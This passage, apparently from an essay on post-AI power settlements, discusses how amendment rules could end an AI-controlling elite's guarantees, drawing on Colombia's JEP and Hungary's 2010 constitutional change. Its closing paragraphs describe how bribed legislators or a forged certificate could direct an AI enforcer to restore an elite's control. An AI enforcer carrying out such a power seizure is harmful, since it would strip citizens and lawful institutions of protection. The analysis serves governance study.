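| Two in a row | 50 per cent | About 4 years |
| Three in a row | 16 per cent | About 8 years |

A majority that keeps winning elections can change the guarantee after a few years even if it never exceeds 55 per cent, whereas under Myanmar's rule it never could. The elite would still face a substantial risk over forty years, and public anger may well last from one election to the next, so the elite would probably want compensation if the guarantee ended this way.

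Courts can also decide whether an amendment goes too far. Colombia amended its constitution in 2017 to oblige public bodies to carry out the peace agreement in good faith until the end of three full presidential terms, in 2030, and its Constitutional Court upheld the amendment. That obligation is now under pressure. In September 2026 two senators filed an amendment to stop the JEP from continuing beyond 2027, according to Las2orillas' *El senador más cercano al Presidente de la Espriella encontró socio* (2026). By 13 November, El Espectador's *¿Cómo va el proyecto que pretende limitar la JEP en 2028?* (2026) gave the limit as 2028 and described the timetable in Congress as tight. Fonseca's *Why Most of De la Espriella’s Legal Agenda Would Not Survive* (2026) reported that constitutional lawyers think abolishing the JEP conflicts with existing rulings.

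An earlier closing date could reward the people who confessed least. *Colonel Mejía's conviction and the countdown for transitional justice* already raises the question of whether some defendants will stay silent and hope that prosecutors run out of time. Bringing the date forward would improve their odds even if the penalties stayed the same. Judges can block such a change, but then a few unelected people decide which majorities' decisions stand, and a government that wants a different ruling has a reason to replace them.

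The technology has to implement whatever amendment procedure the parties choose. The people who hold the update keys for the elite's chips could have a duty to sign an update once a court certifies that two successive parliaments have passed an amendment. A substitute would take over the key of anyone who refused. The elite could then still help block unlawful changes but could no longer veto lawful ones. Treaty-following agents could work similarly, since a lawful amendment would replace the text they consult.

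The danger is that whoever controls the amendment procedure then controls the enforcer. In Hungary's 2010 election, Viktor Orbán's party Fidesz and its small ally won 53 per cent of the vote and just over two thirds of the seats. The constitution required four fifths of parliament to agree on the procedure for writing a new one, but two thirds could repeal that requirement. Fidesz repealed it and passed a new constitution in 2011 with only its own side's votes.

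A former AI-controlling elite might do the same by bribing or blackmailing legislators into restoring its control. Soldiers and officials might hesitate to carry out an amendment that was formally valid but plainly a seizure of power, whereas an AI enforcer trained to accept every certified amendment would carry it out. An attacker who could forge the certificate might not need the legislators.

Negotiators could reduce this risk by making the amendment rule at least as hard to change as anything it protects, and by delaying each amendment until after the next election. They could also let amendments take powers away from the enforcer but never add any. A parliament could then tell the enforcer to stop protecting the elite's shares, but couldn't order it to arrest the opposition. Even this isn't fully safe, since a ruling party could tell the enforcer to stop protecting its rivals and then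 have the police arrest them.
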